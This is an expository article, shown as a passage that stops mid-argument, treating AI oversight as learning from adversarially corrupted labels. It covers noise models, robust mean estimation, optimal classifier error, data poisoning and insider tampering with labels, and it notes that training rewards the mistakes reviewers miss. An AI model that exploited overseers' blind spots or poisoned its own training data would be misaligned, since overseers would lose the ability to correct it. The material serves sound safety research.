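# Learning from partly corrupted labels as a model of AI oversight

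## How is oversight like learning from partly corrupted labels?

Developers train AI systems partly on judgments of their answers. Someone marks an answer correct or incorrect, rates it, or picks the better of two, and training shifts the system towards the kind of answer that was judged favourably. Each judgment is a *label*, and the person, group or AI system that supplies it is an *overseer*. Overseers make mistakes, so some labels are wrong.

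Robust learning theory, a branch of computer science with roots in the statistics of the 1960s, studies this situation in the abstract. Researchers assume that an adversary corrupts a limited fraction of the data, and they prove how much a learning algorithm can still get right. If AI oversight fits the theory's assumptions, the theorems apply to it, and a developer could make definite claims about a system trained on imperfect labels. Whether it fits is an open question, so the comparison still needs to be tested.

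### Why some labels are wrong

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward comes from labels given by people or other AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as potentially brittle. To reduce the number of human labels they need, developers may train a *reward model* on a set of human preferences and use it to score all other answers. A mistake in that set can then affect the scores of many answers.

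Labelling gets harder as the systems get better. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that even the best experts know only one narrow area. Their example is a cardiologist who can rule out heart disease but can't name the disease the patient has. An overseer in that position who must still give a verdict will sometimes guess. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can also lead to *systematic errors*, which overseers make regularly on a recognisable kind of case. Collecting more labels of the same sort does not remove these errors.

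Automatic graders also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to grade models' fixes for real software bugs. OpenAI audited 27.6% of its problems, a subset that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). This means at least about 16% of the whole benchmark has flawed tests. Training a model with such tests would penalise correct work.

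In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a subtler difficulty with training AI systems to do safety research, where many tasks lack clear evaluation criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. Training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and rewards the ones they miss, so the mistakes that survive cluster among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make errors unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this slip, and a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

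Researchers call attempts to deal with these difficulties *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The same paper reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

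### From overseers to a mathematical model

Suppose a company trains a model to write software. Reviewers mark 10,000 of its answers correct or incorrect, and the company trusts that no more than 5% of the marks, or 500, are wrong, but nobody knows which. If 500 are wrong, people who recheck a random 200 should find about ten errors if they can recognize the reviewers' mistakes, but none if they make the same mistakes.

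In learning theory terms, each of the 10,000 examples contains a *question*, x, which is the programming task and the model's answer that the reviewer judges. The *label*, y, is the reviewer's mark, and the *true answer*, c(x), is the mark an error-free reviewer would give. The questions come from a *clean distribution*, D, which is the mix of tasks and answers before any corruption. Theorists also measure error on D. The learner is whatever the company trains on the marks, for example a reward model that predicts whether new code is correct.

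The *adversary* stands for whatever makes labels differ from the true answers, and it need not be a person. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, one of the founding works of the theory, had in mind both an "occasionally faulty teacher" and unreliable communication equipment. They assumed worst-case errors because they found any milder assumption hard to justify. In oversight, the adversary can be ordinary human error, the selection effect that Bowkis and colleagues describe, or an insider who tampers with labels.

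The adversary may change at most a fraction η of the data, called the *corruption rate*. In the example η is 0.05. (Many papers write ε for this quantity. Others use ε for the *excess error*, the extra error that comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as data grow.) Since η is a ceiling, a guarantee for η = 5% has to cover every pattern of up to 500 false marks that the adversary's rules permit, whether scattered or all in one place.

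The true answer, c(x), is the hardest part of the theory to apply to oversight. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, distinguishes three ways a model can seem to fail. The model may be wrong. The grader may reject a correct answer, typically because a rule-based checker does not recognise a formula written in an equivalent form. Or the benchmark may be at fault, because its reference solution is incorrect or the problem is so ambiguous or incomplete that nobody can determine the intended answer. The theory can represent a rejected formula or a bad reference solution as a false label, but its basic version cannot represent an ambiguous problem, which has no c(x).

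AI safety research already contains something close to this mapping. In the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute treats the human overseer as an oracle, a source that answers questions, and considers the assumption that the oracle is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, and we don't know which ones. Irving's subject is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, and the human answers feed into the argument instead of forming a training set. But the assumption about errors has the same form as in learning from partly corrupted labels.

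### Learning from a sample

Leslie Valiant supplied the standard definition of learning from examples in 1984. Researchers now call it *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gives it in modern form. The learner receives n questions, drawn independently from D, each with its true label. It has a class C of candidate rules, and one of these is the true rule c, but the learner does not know which, and it does not know D either. It returns a rule h, its *hypothesis*. The *error* of h is the probability that h gets a fresh question wrong:

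error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm learns the class C if, for every possible c in C and every D, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ, the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Kearns and Li note that, under this definition, a question that almost never comes up adds almost nothing to the error, so a learner can get it wrong and still count as successful. The guarantee may therefore not cover the rare, dangerous cases that an overseer worries about.

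How many examples the learner needs depends on how rich C is. Richness is usually measured by the *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of questions that the rules in C can label in every possible way. Suppose each rule in C marks code correct if it passes at least t tests. A single piece of code can get either label, depending on t. But if one piece passes three tests and another passes seven, no value of t marks the first correct and the second incorrect. The class therefore cannot label any pair in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. A richer class can fit more accidental patterns, so the learner needs more data to tell the real pattern from the accidental ones.

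The simplest general method of learning is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. With the test-counting rules, ERM means trying every threshold t and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest of the 10,000 marks. A false mark counts as much as a true one, so an adversary who can make a bad rule agree with more marks than the good rule does will get the bad rule chosen. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes brute-force search through all the rules as effective but typically inefficient. For a large neural network such a search is infeasible, so ordinary training only approximates ERM.

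### What the adversary may change and what it sees

Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, define an adversary by the changes it may make and what it knows about the sample. Every change has a cost, which is infinite if the rules forbid the change, and the average cost per example may not exceed 1. With 10,000 examples, the total cost can therefore be at most 10,000. If each permitted change costs 1/η, which is 20 in the software example, the adversary can make up to 500 changes.

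Adversaries also differ in what they know. An *oblivious adversary* chooses how to corrupt the distribution before anyone draws the sample. An *adaptive adversary* sees the drawn sample and then chooses what to corrupt. A misleading line in the reviewers' guidelines resembles oblivious corruption, because it was there before the first answer came in. Someone who edits the finished file of marks is an adaptive adversary. How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample is a separate mathematical question.

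The oldest of the standard models comes from statistics. In a 1960 paper on contaminated distributions, John Tukey drew attention to how badly small departures from their assumptions can affect some conventional methods. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, calls Tukey apparently the first to recognise how extreme that sensitivity is. He quotes Tukey's reasoning that people will detect gross departures, so the practical worry is the "indetectable or barely detectable" kind. The same reasoning applies to labels, since someone usually notices and corrects a reviewer's glaring mistakes.

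In 1964 Peter Huber put contamination into a simple formula. The data come from a mixture

D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE,

in which the adversary picks E, the source of the bad examples, in advance. This is *Huber* or *additive* contamination. The adversary puts bad examples in and cannot select good ones to take out. Statisticians also study the reverse, subtractive contamination, in which the adversary only deletes; reviewers who skip whatever they find hard would have a similar effect.

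*Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (Valiant, 1985) extended the definition of PAC learning to cover errors, a year after PAC learning was introduced. Kearns and Li then developed the general theory of these errors, which they called malicious. Under *malicious noise*, examples arrive one at a time, and each has an independent chance η of going to an adversary, who may replace both the question and the label with anything. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution, the learner's internal state and every example so far. It does not know which examples will come next, and it cannot choose which ones it gets to replace. Valiant suspected that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates" (quoted in Kearns and Li).

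Soon afterwards, Angluin and Laird proposed a much milder model, *random label flips*, in which nobody chooses which labels are wrong. Each label flips with the same probability η, whatever the question, and η must be below one half because at one half the labels carry no information.

*Agnostic noise*, which dates from the early 1990s, falls between random and malicious noise. The adversary leaves the questions unchanged but commits in advance to a false rule f, which differs from the true rule c on at most a fraction η of the clean distribution. The learner sees only f's labels. Blanc points out that theorists measure error in this model either as disagreement with c or as disagreement with f. In oversight, c is what is right and f is what the overseers reward. A system that matches f perfectly has learned the overseers' mistakes along with their knowledge, so the error that matters for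 safety is disagreement with c.

The harshest of the models is *nasty noise*, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (conference version 1999, journal version 2002). The adversary sees the entire clean sample, picks the examples it most wants to remove, and replaces them with examples of its choice. The number it may replace follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn. In the software example, that is 500, give or take about 22. Kearns and Li had already remarked that the adversary could be allowed to modify a fixed fraction of the whole sample. Statisticians know the model as strong contamination. If the adversary may alter only the labels, the result is *nasty classification noise*, the adaptive version of agnostic noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues explain the gap between nasty and malicious noise by splitting each replacement into a removal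 and an addition. The nasty adversary does both, while the malicious one, roughly speaking, can only add. They also note that both models are closely connected to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a training set.

Each model has a rough counterpart among the ways in which overseers fail:

| Noise model | What may change | What the adversary knows | An overseer failure it resembles |
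|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Any label, with probability η | Nothing: chance does the work | A tired reviewer now and then clicks the wrong button |
| Agnostic | Labels only, on a fraction η of the clean distribution | The true rule and D, but not the sample (oblivious) | All the reviewers share a blind spot and pass every answer with a certain flaw |
| Huber (additive) | Bad examples join the data and make up a fraction η | The true rule and D, but not the sample (oblivious) | The company buys some of its marked answers from a careless supplier |
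| Malicious | Whole examples, each with an independent chance η | The true rule, D, the learner's state and past examples, but not future ones (partly adaptive) | One reviewer in twenty is dishonest, and answers go to reviewers by lot |
| Nasty | Whole examples of the adversary's choice, a fraction η of the sample | Everything, including the whole sample (adaptive) | An insider edits the finished file, or reviewers fail exactly where a false mark does most harm |

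Suppose the corruption rate is 5% and about 300 of the 10,000 answers (3%) contain a subtle security hole, so all 300 should be marked "incorrect". Random flips would make about 15 of those marks wrong and leave 285 right. An agnostic adversary can flip all 300, which uses only three of its five percentage points. Under Huber contamination or malicious noise, about 9,500 examples stay clean, and about 285 of them show the hole with the right mark. The adversary can make all 500 of its own examples show the same hole and mark them "correct", so false marks outnumber true ones by 500 to 285. A nasty adversary can flip the 300 genuine marks and replace 200 unrelated examples with more examples of the hole, also marked "correct". The learner then sees 500 false marks on this kind of code and no true ones. A company that counted only the wrong labels would find a corruption rate of 5% or less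 in every case.

### What the mapping takes for granted

A guarantee of this kind covers a real training run only if one of the rows in the table describes the overseers well enough and somebody knows a value of η that they do not exceed. Both conditions have to be checked empirically, by finding out how often graders err and whether their errors are scattered or clustered.

Learning from partly corrupted labels also assumes a fixed distribution D, which may not hold in reinforcement learning. Reviewers mark answers from the model being trained, so the answers change as the model changes. Reviewers who misjudge 5% of ordinary code may do far worse on code from a model that training has pushed towards whatever reviewers approve. Irving raises the corresponding problem for debate, where human errors may be rare on the questions that people normally receive but common on those that trained debaters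 put to them. A commenter on Irving's post asked how anyone could verify the cap on errors by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to check against, which helps estimate the error rate, but only for someone who already knows which distribution of questions to sample.

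## How can an estimate stay accurate when some of the data are bad?

The simplest thing to learn from a set of labels is their average. Suppose 100 reviewers rate an answer from 0 to 10 and the mean rating is 7. If an adversary replaces five ratings of 7 with 0, the mean falls to 6.65. The fixed scale limits the damage, because an adversary who controls a fraction η of the ratings can move the mean by at most η times the length of the scale, which here is half a point. If reviewers could enter any number, a single rating of 1,000,000 would raise the mean to about 10,007.

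The *median*, the middle value of the sorted ratings, barely moves in either case. Five replacements shift it by at most five places in the sorted list, and if most reviewers gave a 7, it stays at 7. The shift depends only on how many bad ratings fall on each side of the middle, so making those ratings more extreme doesn't move the median any further.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad data by its *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. *Breakdown and Groups II* (Davies and Gather, 2004) credits the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. The mean of 100 unbounded values has a breakdown point of 1/100, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The median has a breakdown point of about one half.

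No sensible estimator can have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose 50 of 100 values lie around 7, and the other 50 repeat the same pattern around 1,007. Nothing in the data shows which group is good. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, use the same symmetry to explain why estimation looks impossible once half the data are bad. A learner that faces a corrupted majority needs extra information, such as a few labels known to be good. Davies and Gather point out that the limit applies to estimators that shift with the data, so that adding 10 to every value adds 10 to the estimate. A useless rule that always answers "7" has a breakdown point of 1, because bad data cannot change its answer.

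An estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down, so an overseer also needs to know how large the error is when η is small. Suppose the good values follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the adversary replaces a random 5% of them with huge numbers. The median moves to the point with 52.6% of the remaining good values below it, which is about 0.07 standard deviations above the true centre. Doubling η to 10% roughly doubles the error.

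### Why many dimensions are harder

For each labelled example, the algorithm that trains a large model computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each adjustable parameter would affect the model's error. The algorithm averages the gradients of many examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly, so a false label affects training by adding a bad gradient to the average. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that a method for estimating means robustly can therefore be a building block for many other learning tasks.

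Let k be the number of entries in each list. Most papers call this d, but here d stands for the VC dimension. Each list is a point in k-dimensional space, and an estimate's error is its straight-line distance from the true mean. Suppose the good points are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error that can grow with the number of coordinates, k, even if the fraction of bad points, η, stays the same. Bad points with huge values in every coordinate push all k medians the same way. If 5% of the points are bad, each median is off by about 0.07, so by Pythagoras's theorem the total error is about 0.07√k, or about 7 with 10,000 coordinates. In general, the error is of order η√k. The *geometric median*, the point whose total distance to the data is smallest, has the same weakness when the bad points all lie in one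 direction.

Throwing away points that lie far from the rest is unreliable in many dimensions, because the good points are also far from the mean. With k coordinates, the squared distance of a good point from the mean is a sum of k squares that average 1 each, so when k is 10,000, nearly all the good points lie about 100 units from the mean. The adversary can put its 5% of the points together at a single spot that is also 100 units away. A rule strict enough to discard them would discard the good points as well, and if they stay, they shift the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, had already shown that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(k + 1).

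Tukey had proposed a better median for many dimensions, one that takes account of every direction in the space. On Gaussian data its error is of order η whatever the dimension. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast as k grows. For decades, statisticians had accurate methods that were too slow to run in high dimensions and fast methods whose error grew with k.

### The filter algorithm

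*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presents a fast algorithm whose error does not depend on the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another that year, whose error grows very slowly with the dimension.

The cluster of bad points in the example above is at an ordinary distance from the mean, but along its own direction it is 100 standard deviations out, while almost every good point is within 3 or 4. This raises the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in that direction from 1 to about 476. More generally, if a fraction η of the points shifts the mean by s, those points must be on average at least s/η out in the direction of the shift, which adds about s²/η to the variance there. The adversary therefore can't shift the mean far without inflating the variance in some direction.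 If it scatters its points in random directions, their effects mostly cancel.

The filter algorithm uses this fact as follows:

1. Remove any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean of the remaining points and their *covariance matrix*, a table from which one can work out the variance in any direction.
3. Find the direction with the largest variance.
4. If that variance is as small as clean data allow, stop and return the mean.
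5. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than clean data would supply, and remove all of them.
6. Go back to step 2 with the points that are left.

Step 5 usually removes some good points too, so the choice of cutoff matters. In Gaussian data, the fraction of good points more than T standard deviations out in a given direction is at most about 2e^(−T²/2). The algorithm looks for a T at which the observed fraction is more than about four times this bound, so most of the points it removes must be bad. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists whenever the variance is still too large. Each pass therefore removes more bad points than good ones, and because the number of bad points is limited, the algorithm must eventually stop.

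Stopping at step 4 is safe even though bad points may remain. If the largest variance exceeds its clean value by λ, the remaining bad points can shift the mean only by order √(ηλ), plus a small term for good points that the adversary deleted. For Gaussian data, the algorithm stops when λ is of order η ln(1/η), which is about 0.15 at η = 5%. The remaining shift is then of order √(0.05 × 0.15), or about 0.09, compared with 5 for the plain mean of the same data.

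A year later, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) tested an improved version of the filter on a laptop, using Gaussian data in 100 to 400 dimensions with 10% of the points made bad. The errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and simple pruning all grew with the dimension. The filter's error was almost the same as that of an average over only the good points.

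### How much error must remain

A large enough sample of clean data brings the estimate as close to the truth as desired, but when some of the data are corrupted, some error remains however large the sample is. The size of that error depends on how the clean data are distributed.

Suppose all that anyone knows about the clean values is that their standard deviation is at most 1, and the adversary may change 4% of them. Consider two possibilities:

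- Every clean value is 0, so the mean is 0.
- 96% of the clean values are 0 and 4% are 5. The mean is 0.2, and the variance is 0.04 × 25 − 0.2² = 0.96, which is within the limit.

In the second case, the adversary can replace every 5 with a 0. The learner then sees only zeros in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Since the true means are 0.2 apart, that answer is wrong by at least 0.1 in one case. More data would not reduce this error because the learner would still see only zeros.

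The same construction works for any η and any limit σ on the standard deviation. A fraction η of the values can lie σ/√η from the rest without breaking the limit, and hiding them shifts the mean by η × σ/√η = σ√η. The adversary can't do much better. In data with standard deviation σ, any fraction η of the values lies on average no more than σ/√η from the mean, so a larger shift would need bad values extreme enough to inflate the variance, which the filter would detect. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a version of the filter reaches an error of order σ√η in any number of dimensions, where σ is now the largest standard deviation in any direction. This guarantee holds even under nasty noise, but an adversary can create the same ambiguity without seeing the sample. If every clean value is 0, it can replace a random 4% of them with 5s, and the data then look just like uncorrupted data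 from the second case. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) describes adaptive and oblivious adversaries as equally powerful for estimating a mean.

Gaussian data have fewer extreme values to hide. The top 4% of a Gaussian lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations out, so deleting it moves the mean by only about 0.09 standard deviations. And if the learner knows that the clean data are exactly Gaussian, the missing tail is itself a clue. These are the best possible rates, leaving out constant factors:

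| What the learner may assume about the clean data | Best guaranteed error | At η = 4% | At η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit | – | – |
| Standard deviation at most σ in every direction | σ√η | 0.2σ | 0.1σ |
| Standard deviation σ in every direction, tails as thin as a Gaussian's | ση√ln(1/η) | 0.07σ | 0.02σ |
| Exactly Gaussian, standard deviation σ in every direction | ση | 0.04σ | 0.01σ |

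On Gaussian data the filter reaches the third rate. Diakonikolas and Kane report evidence that no fast algorithm from a broad class can improve on that rate under nasty noise. The second row matters most if little is known about the overseers. In that case, a company that cuts its corruption rate to a quarter of its previous value only halves the guaranteed error.

Each of these rates depends on an assumption about the clean data that a learner cannot confirm from the corrupted data. For example, a learner who sees only zeros can't tell whether the clean values had a tail. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) use an extreme case in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* to show that some assumption is unavoidable. They construct a family of distributions in which a single point reveals which distribution the data come from, so learning is easy from clean data but impossible after an adversary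 deletes that point. They also prove that an adversary who only adds bad data can never do this kind of damage. For oversight, this suggests that the cases reviewers skip may matter as much as the ones they get wrong.

### The argument from honest disagreement

When the data come from people, σ partly measures how much honest people differ. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues from this that a large model can't be both highly accurate and secure. Training averages gradients from many people's data, and honest people differ widely. For example, some will complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams. Malicious people can hide among such differences, and the larger the model, the more room they have to hide.

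The theorem behind the argument concerns N people who each contribute one list of numbers. Up to f of them are malicious, and every list lies within a distance Δ of some centre. Suppose that, along one direction, 95 of 100 people send −Δ and five send +Δ. If the five are malicious, the honest mean is −Δ. But the five could instead be honest, with five malicious people among the other 95, in which case the honest mean is about −0.89Δ. The data are the same in both cases, so any method is wrong by at least 0.05Δ in one of them. In general, the unavoidable error is fΔ/(N − f), or roughly ηΔ.

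El-Mhamdi and colleagues then assume that Δ grows like √k. A model with 10¹² parameters gives Δ = 10⁶, so even if only one person in a thousand is malicious, no method can guarantee an error much below 1,000.

That number is only a thousandth of Δ. If the learner first pulls back any list that lies outside the allowed distance, plain averaging has an error of at most about 2ηΔ, which is nearly as good as the theorem permits. The malicious people therefore have roughly as much influence as they would in a vote. The theorem is about the distance between lists of numbers, not the effect on the model's answers. An error of 1,000 spread evenly over 10¹² parameters changes each one by 0.001, but the same error could do real harm if it were concentrated on the few directions that govern one behaviour.

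A more serious weakness is that Δ can be large even when σ is small. Suppose honest people differ in scattered ways, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their lists lie about 10⁶ from the mean, so Δ is as large as El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume, but at η = 0.1% the rate σ√η is only about 0.03. The theorem's worst case requires an honest bloc of one person in a thousand who all differ from everyone else in the same direction by 2Δ, or two million units, which would make σ about 63,000 in that direction. So the argument is much stronger when honest people disagree in blocs, for instance along political lines, than when each person differs in their own way.

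This reply is limited in practice because the filter needs on the order of k/η data points to guarantee an error of order σ√η. With k = 10¹² parameters and η = 0.1%, that means 10¹⁵ people. A developer could apply the filter to a much shorter summary of each person's labels, but then the guarantee would cover only the summary.

Where blocs do exist, the theorem describes a real dilemma, because a method that ignores a small malicious group will also ignore an honest minority that looks the same. In one of the 2017 experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues took genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which form a rough map of Europe when plotted in two dimensions, and added bad points that ruined the map. The filter largely restored it but also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset. The researchers thought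 it reasonable for any robust algorithm to treat those four as outliers. That may be acceptable for a map of Europe, but it is harder to accept when the people removed are the only reviewers who speak a certain language or know a certain field.

How much of this applies to oversight depends on what the overseers judge. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure when most people are honest, the honest people's data all follow the same distribution, and each of them supplies enough data. They also note that people usually agree when they label a single image or the emotion in a text. Competent reviewers should also mostly agree on whether a program gives the right output, so σ should be small for that task. The same agreement can't be expected on questions such as whether an essay on abortion is fair. More labels from each person would average out that person's random variation,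 but the disagreement between people would remain. It is also unclear why the honest average should be the target. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that a model should imitate the average honest user, since honest people spread hate speech and misinformation too.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. If 95 of 100 reviewers share a blind spot and pass code with a certain security hole, the marks on that code hardly vary. A filter tuned to such a small σ may then treat the five who noticed the hole as outliers and remove them.

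## How accurate can a classifier be when part of its training data is corrupted?

A model trained on overseers' marks of "correct" or "incorrect" is a *classifier*, which assigns one of those two labels to each new answer. Random mistakes in the marks do no lasting harm, because their effect disappears with enough data. But an adversary's changes can leave an error of about the corruption rate η, no matter how many marks the learner collects. Theorists have known this for decades, but they did not determine the exact size of the error for classifiers that may answer at random until 2026.

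### Random mistakes wash out

A rival rule might match the true rule except that it passes the 300 answers, out of the earlier 10,000, that have a security hole. Only the marks on those 300 answers affect which of the two rules empirical risk minimisation (ERM) prefers. At a flip rate of 5%, about 285 of those marks favour the true rule and 15 favour the rival, as before. At 45%, the expected split is 165 to 135, and chance would give the rival the majority in about one sample in 25. With 100 times as much data, the split at 45% is about 16,500 to 13,500, and chance will practically never reverse a lead that large.

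If each mark is flipped with probability η, a rule that is wrong on a fraction e of the questions disagrees with an expected fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the resulting marks. The true rule has e = 0, so it has the fewest expected disagreements whenever η is below one half. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, also showed that a learner can estimate η from the data, knowing only that it is below one half.

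A higher flip rate requires more data. If the flip rate is η = 1/2 − Δ, then on the order of d/(εΔ²) examples are enough for ERM, ignoring logarithmic factors, according to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*. Raising the flip rate from 5% to 45% multiplies that number by 81. If overseers' mistakes really were random, more labels could therefore make up for them.

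### Why ERM can double the corruption rate

An adversary's quota grows with the sample. At η = 5% it may change 500 of 10,000 examples or 50,000 of a million, so collecting more data doesn't outvote it. ERM still comes with a guarantee, which follows from counting mistakes. Suppose a nasty adversary has seen the whole sample and replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples:

1. The true rule agrees with every genuine example that is left, so it makes at most 500 mistakes on the corrupted sample.
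2. ERM returns the rule h with the fewest mistakes, so h also makes at most 500.
3. All of these mistakes may fall on genuine examples, if h agrees with everything the adversary planted.
4. h may also be wrong on all 500 examples that the adversary removed, which the learner never saw.

In the worst case, h is wrong on 1,000 of the original 10,000 examples, a fraction of 2η. Those examples were a fair sample of the clean distribution, so if the sample is large compared with the VC dimension d, the error of h on new questions is at most 2η + ε. Bshouty and colleagues proved this bound when they introduced nasty noise.

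Under agnostic noise, where the adversary commits to a false rule f, the bound is also 2η. ERM finds a rule that differs from f on at most about η of the questions, and f differs from the truth on at most η. Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose which examples disappear, so the remaining genuine examples are still a fair sample. ERM makes at most ηn mistakes on these roughly (1 − η)n examples, so its error is at most about η/(1 − η), or 5.3% at η = 5%.

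A classifier trained on labels that are 95% correct may be correct only 90% of the time, which would make it less accurate than the people who labeled its data.

### When half the marks on a question are false

No other method can guarantee an error rate below 2η if its classifier must always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a standard piece of code makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 answers that reviewers see. Theorists call an input this common a *heavy point*. Two candidate truths differ only in whether this code is correct. The adversary flips 500 of the 1,000 marks.

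The learner now sees 500 marks for each answer, whichever candidate is true. A deterministic classifier must give the same answer every time the code comes up. Under one of the two candidates that answer is always wrong, so the error is 10%, or 2η. More data doesn't help, because the marks remain evenly split.

A *randomised hypothesis* can toss a coin each time it judges the disputed code. It is then wrong half the time in either case, so its error is 5%, or η. The coin gives no information about the code, but it halves the worst-case error because the learner no longer commits to a single guess that could be wrong every time. Blanc argues that learners should have this option because the adversary in the proof in effect uses a random rule itself. Blanc also compares the output to a weather forecast, where a probability is more useful than a yes or no. A reward model that gives the disputed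 code a middling score does something similar.

The doubling depends on the heavy point. If the disputed 10% consisted of 1,000 different pieces of code, each equally common, the classifier could toss one coin for each piece in advance and stick to the results. It would be wrong on about 500 of them, give or take 16, so its error would again be close to 5%. Blanc proves that fixing the coin tosses in advance adds an error of at most order √p, where p is the probability of the most common question. Long answers to programming tasks seldom repeat word for word, so reward models may face few heavy points. A company could also check any heavy points with special care.

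### The best possible error rates

In April 2026 Blanc found the optimal error of randomised hypotheses for each of the main adversarial models. The table leaves out the excess error ε:

| Noise model | Best deterministic error | At η = 10% | Best randomised error | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, clean distribution unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
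| Nasty, clean distribution known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Agnostic | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

These are worst cases over classes and distributions, so a learner may do better on a particular problem.

In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can get its error below η/(2(1 − η)) under malicious noise. With a sample of reasonable size, however, they could only reduce the error to 6/7 of the deterministic error. Whether a learner could reach the limit with a reasonable sample remained open until Blanc's learner did so with order d/ε² examples.

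In the agnostic row, the error of η is the overseers' own error rate, so in the worst case even the best possible training produces a system only as accurate as its overseers. A learner cannot always reach this accuracy by copying the overseers, because their mistakes need not follow any pattern that it can pick up from a sample. A learner that fits their labels with a simple rule can end up with twice their error.

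Under nasty noise, knowing the clean distribution reduces the remaining error by a third. Blanc's proof uses a construction like this one, with η = 10%. Two pieces of code, A and B, each make up 10% of the clean distribution, and thousands of rare pieces make up the other 80%. Any combination of correct and incorrect pieces is possible. The adversary deletes nearly every copy of A, leaves a few with false marks, and replaces the deleted copies with wrongly marked copies of B.

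B now makes up 20% of the data, and its marks are evenly split. The learner can guess at random on B, which adds 5 percentage points of error. A looks like any other rare piece of code with consistent marks. The learner can't reject the marks on all rare code, because nearly all of them are right. It therefore accepts the false marks on A, which adds another 10 points. The total error is 15%, or 3η/2. A learner that knew how common A should be would notice that A had almost vanished from the data.

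### One hypothesis for every possible truth

Blanc's method is easiest to follow for agnostic noise. The learner doesn't know which rule is true, but it can work out what would follow if a given rule c were. Every mark that disagrees with c would then be false. Blanc therefore looks for a hypothesis h that meets the following condition for every rule c in the class at once:

error(h, c) ≤ (fraction of the marks that disagree with c) + ε.

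If a rule disagrees with 40% of the marks, h may differ from that rule on up to 40% of the questions. The true rule disagrees with only about a fraction η of the marks, so the error of h against the truth is at most about η + ε. The learner doesn't need to know the true rule or η. In the heavy-point example, each of the two candidates disagrees with 5% of the marks, and a coin toss has an error of exactly 5% against both.

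Blanc proves that one h can meet all these conditions together by using the *minimax lemma*, a result about two-player games that John von Neumann published in 1928. One player picks h, possibly at random, and the opponent picks the rule on which h does worst. By the lemma, some randomised h meets every condition if an easier task is always possible: given any known weights on the rules, find an h that meets the conditions on average.

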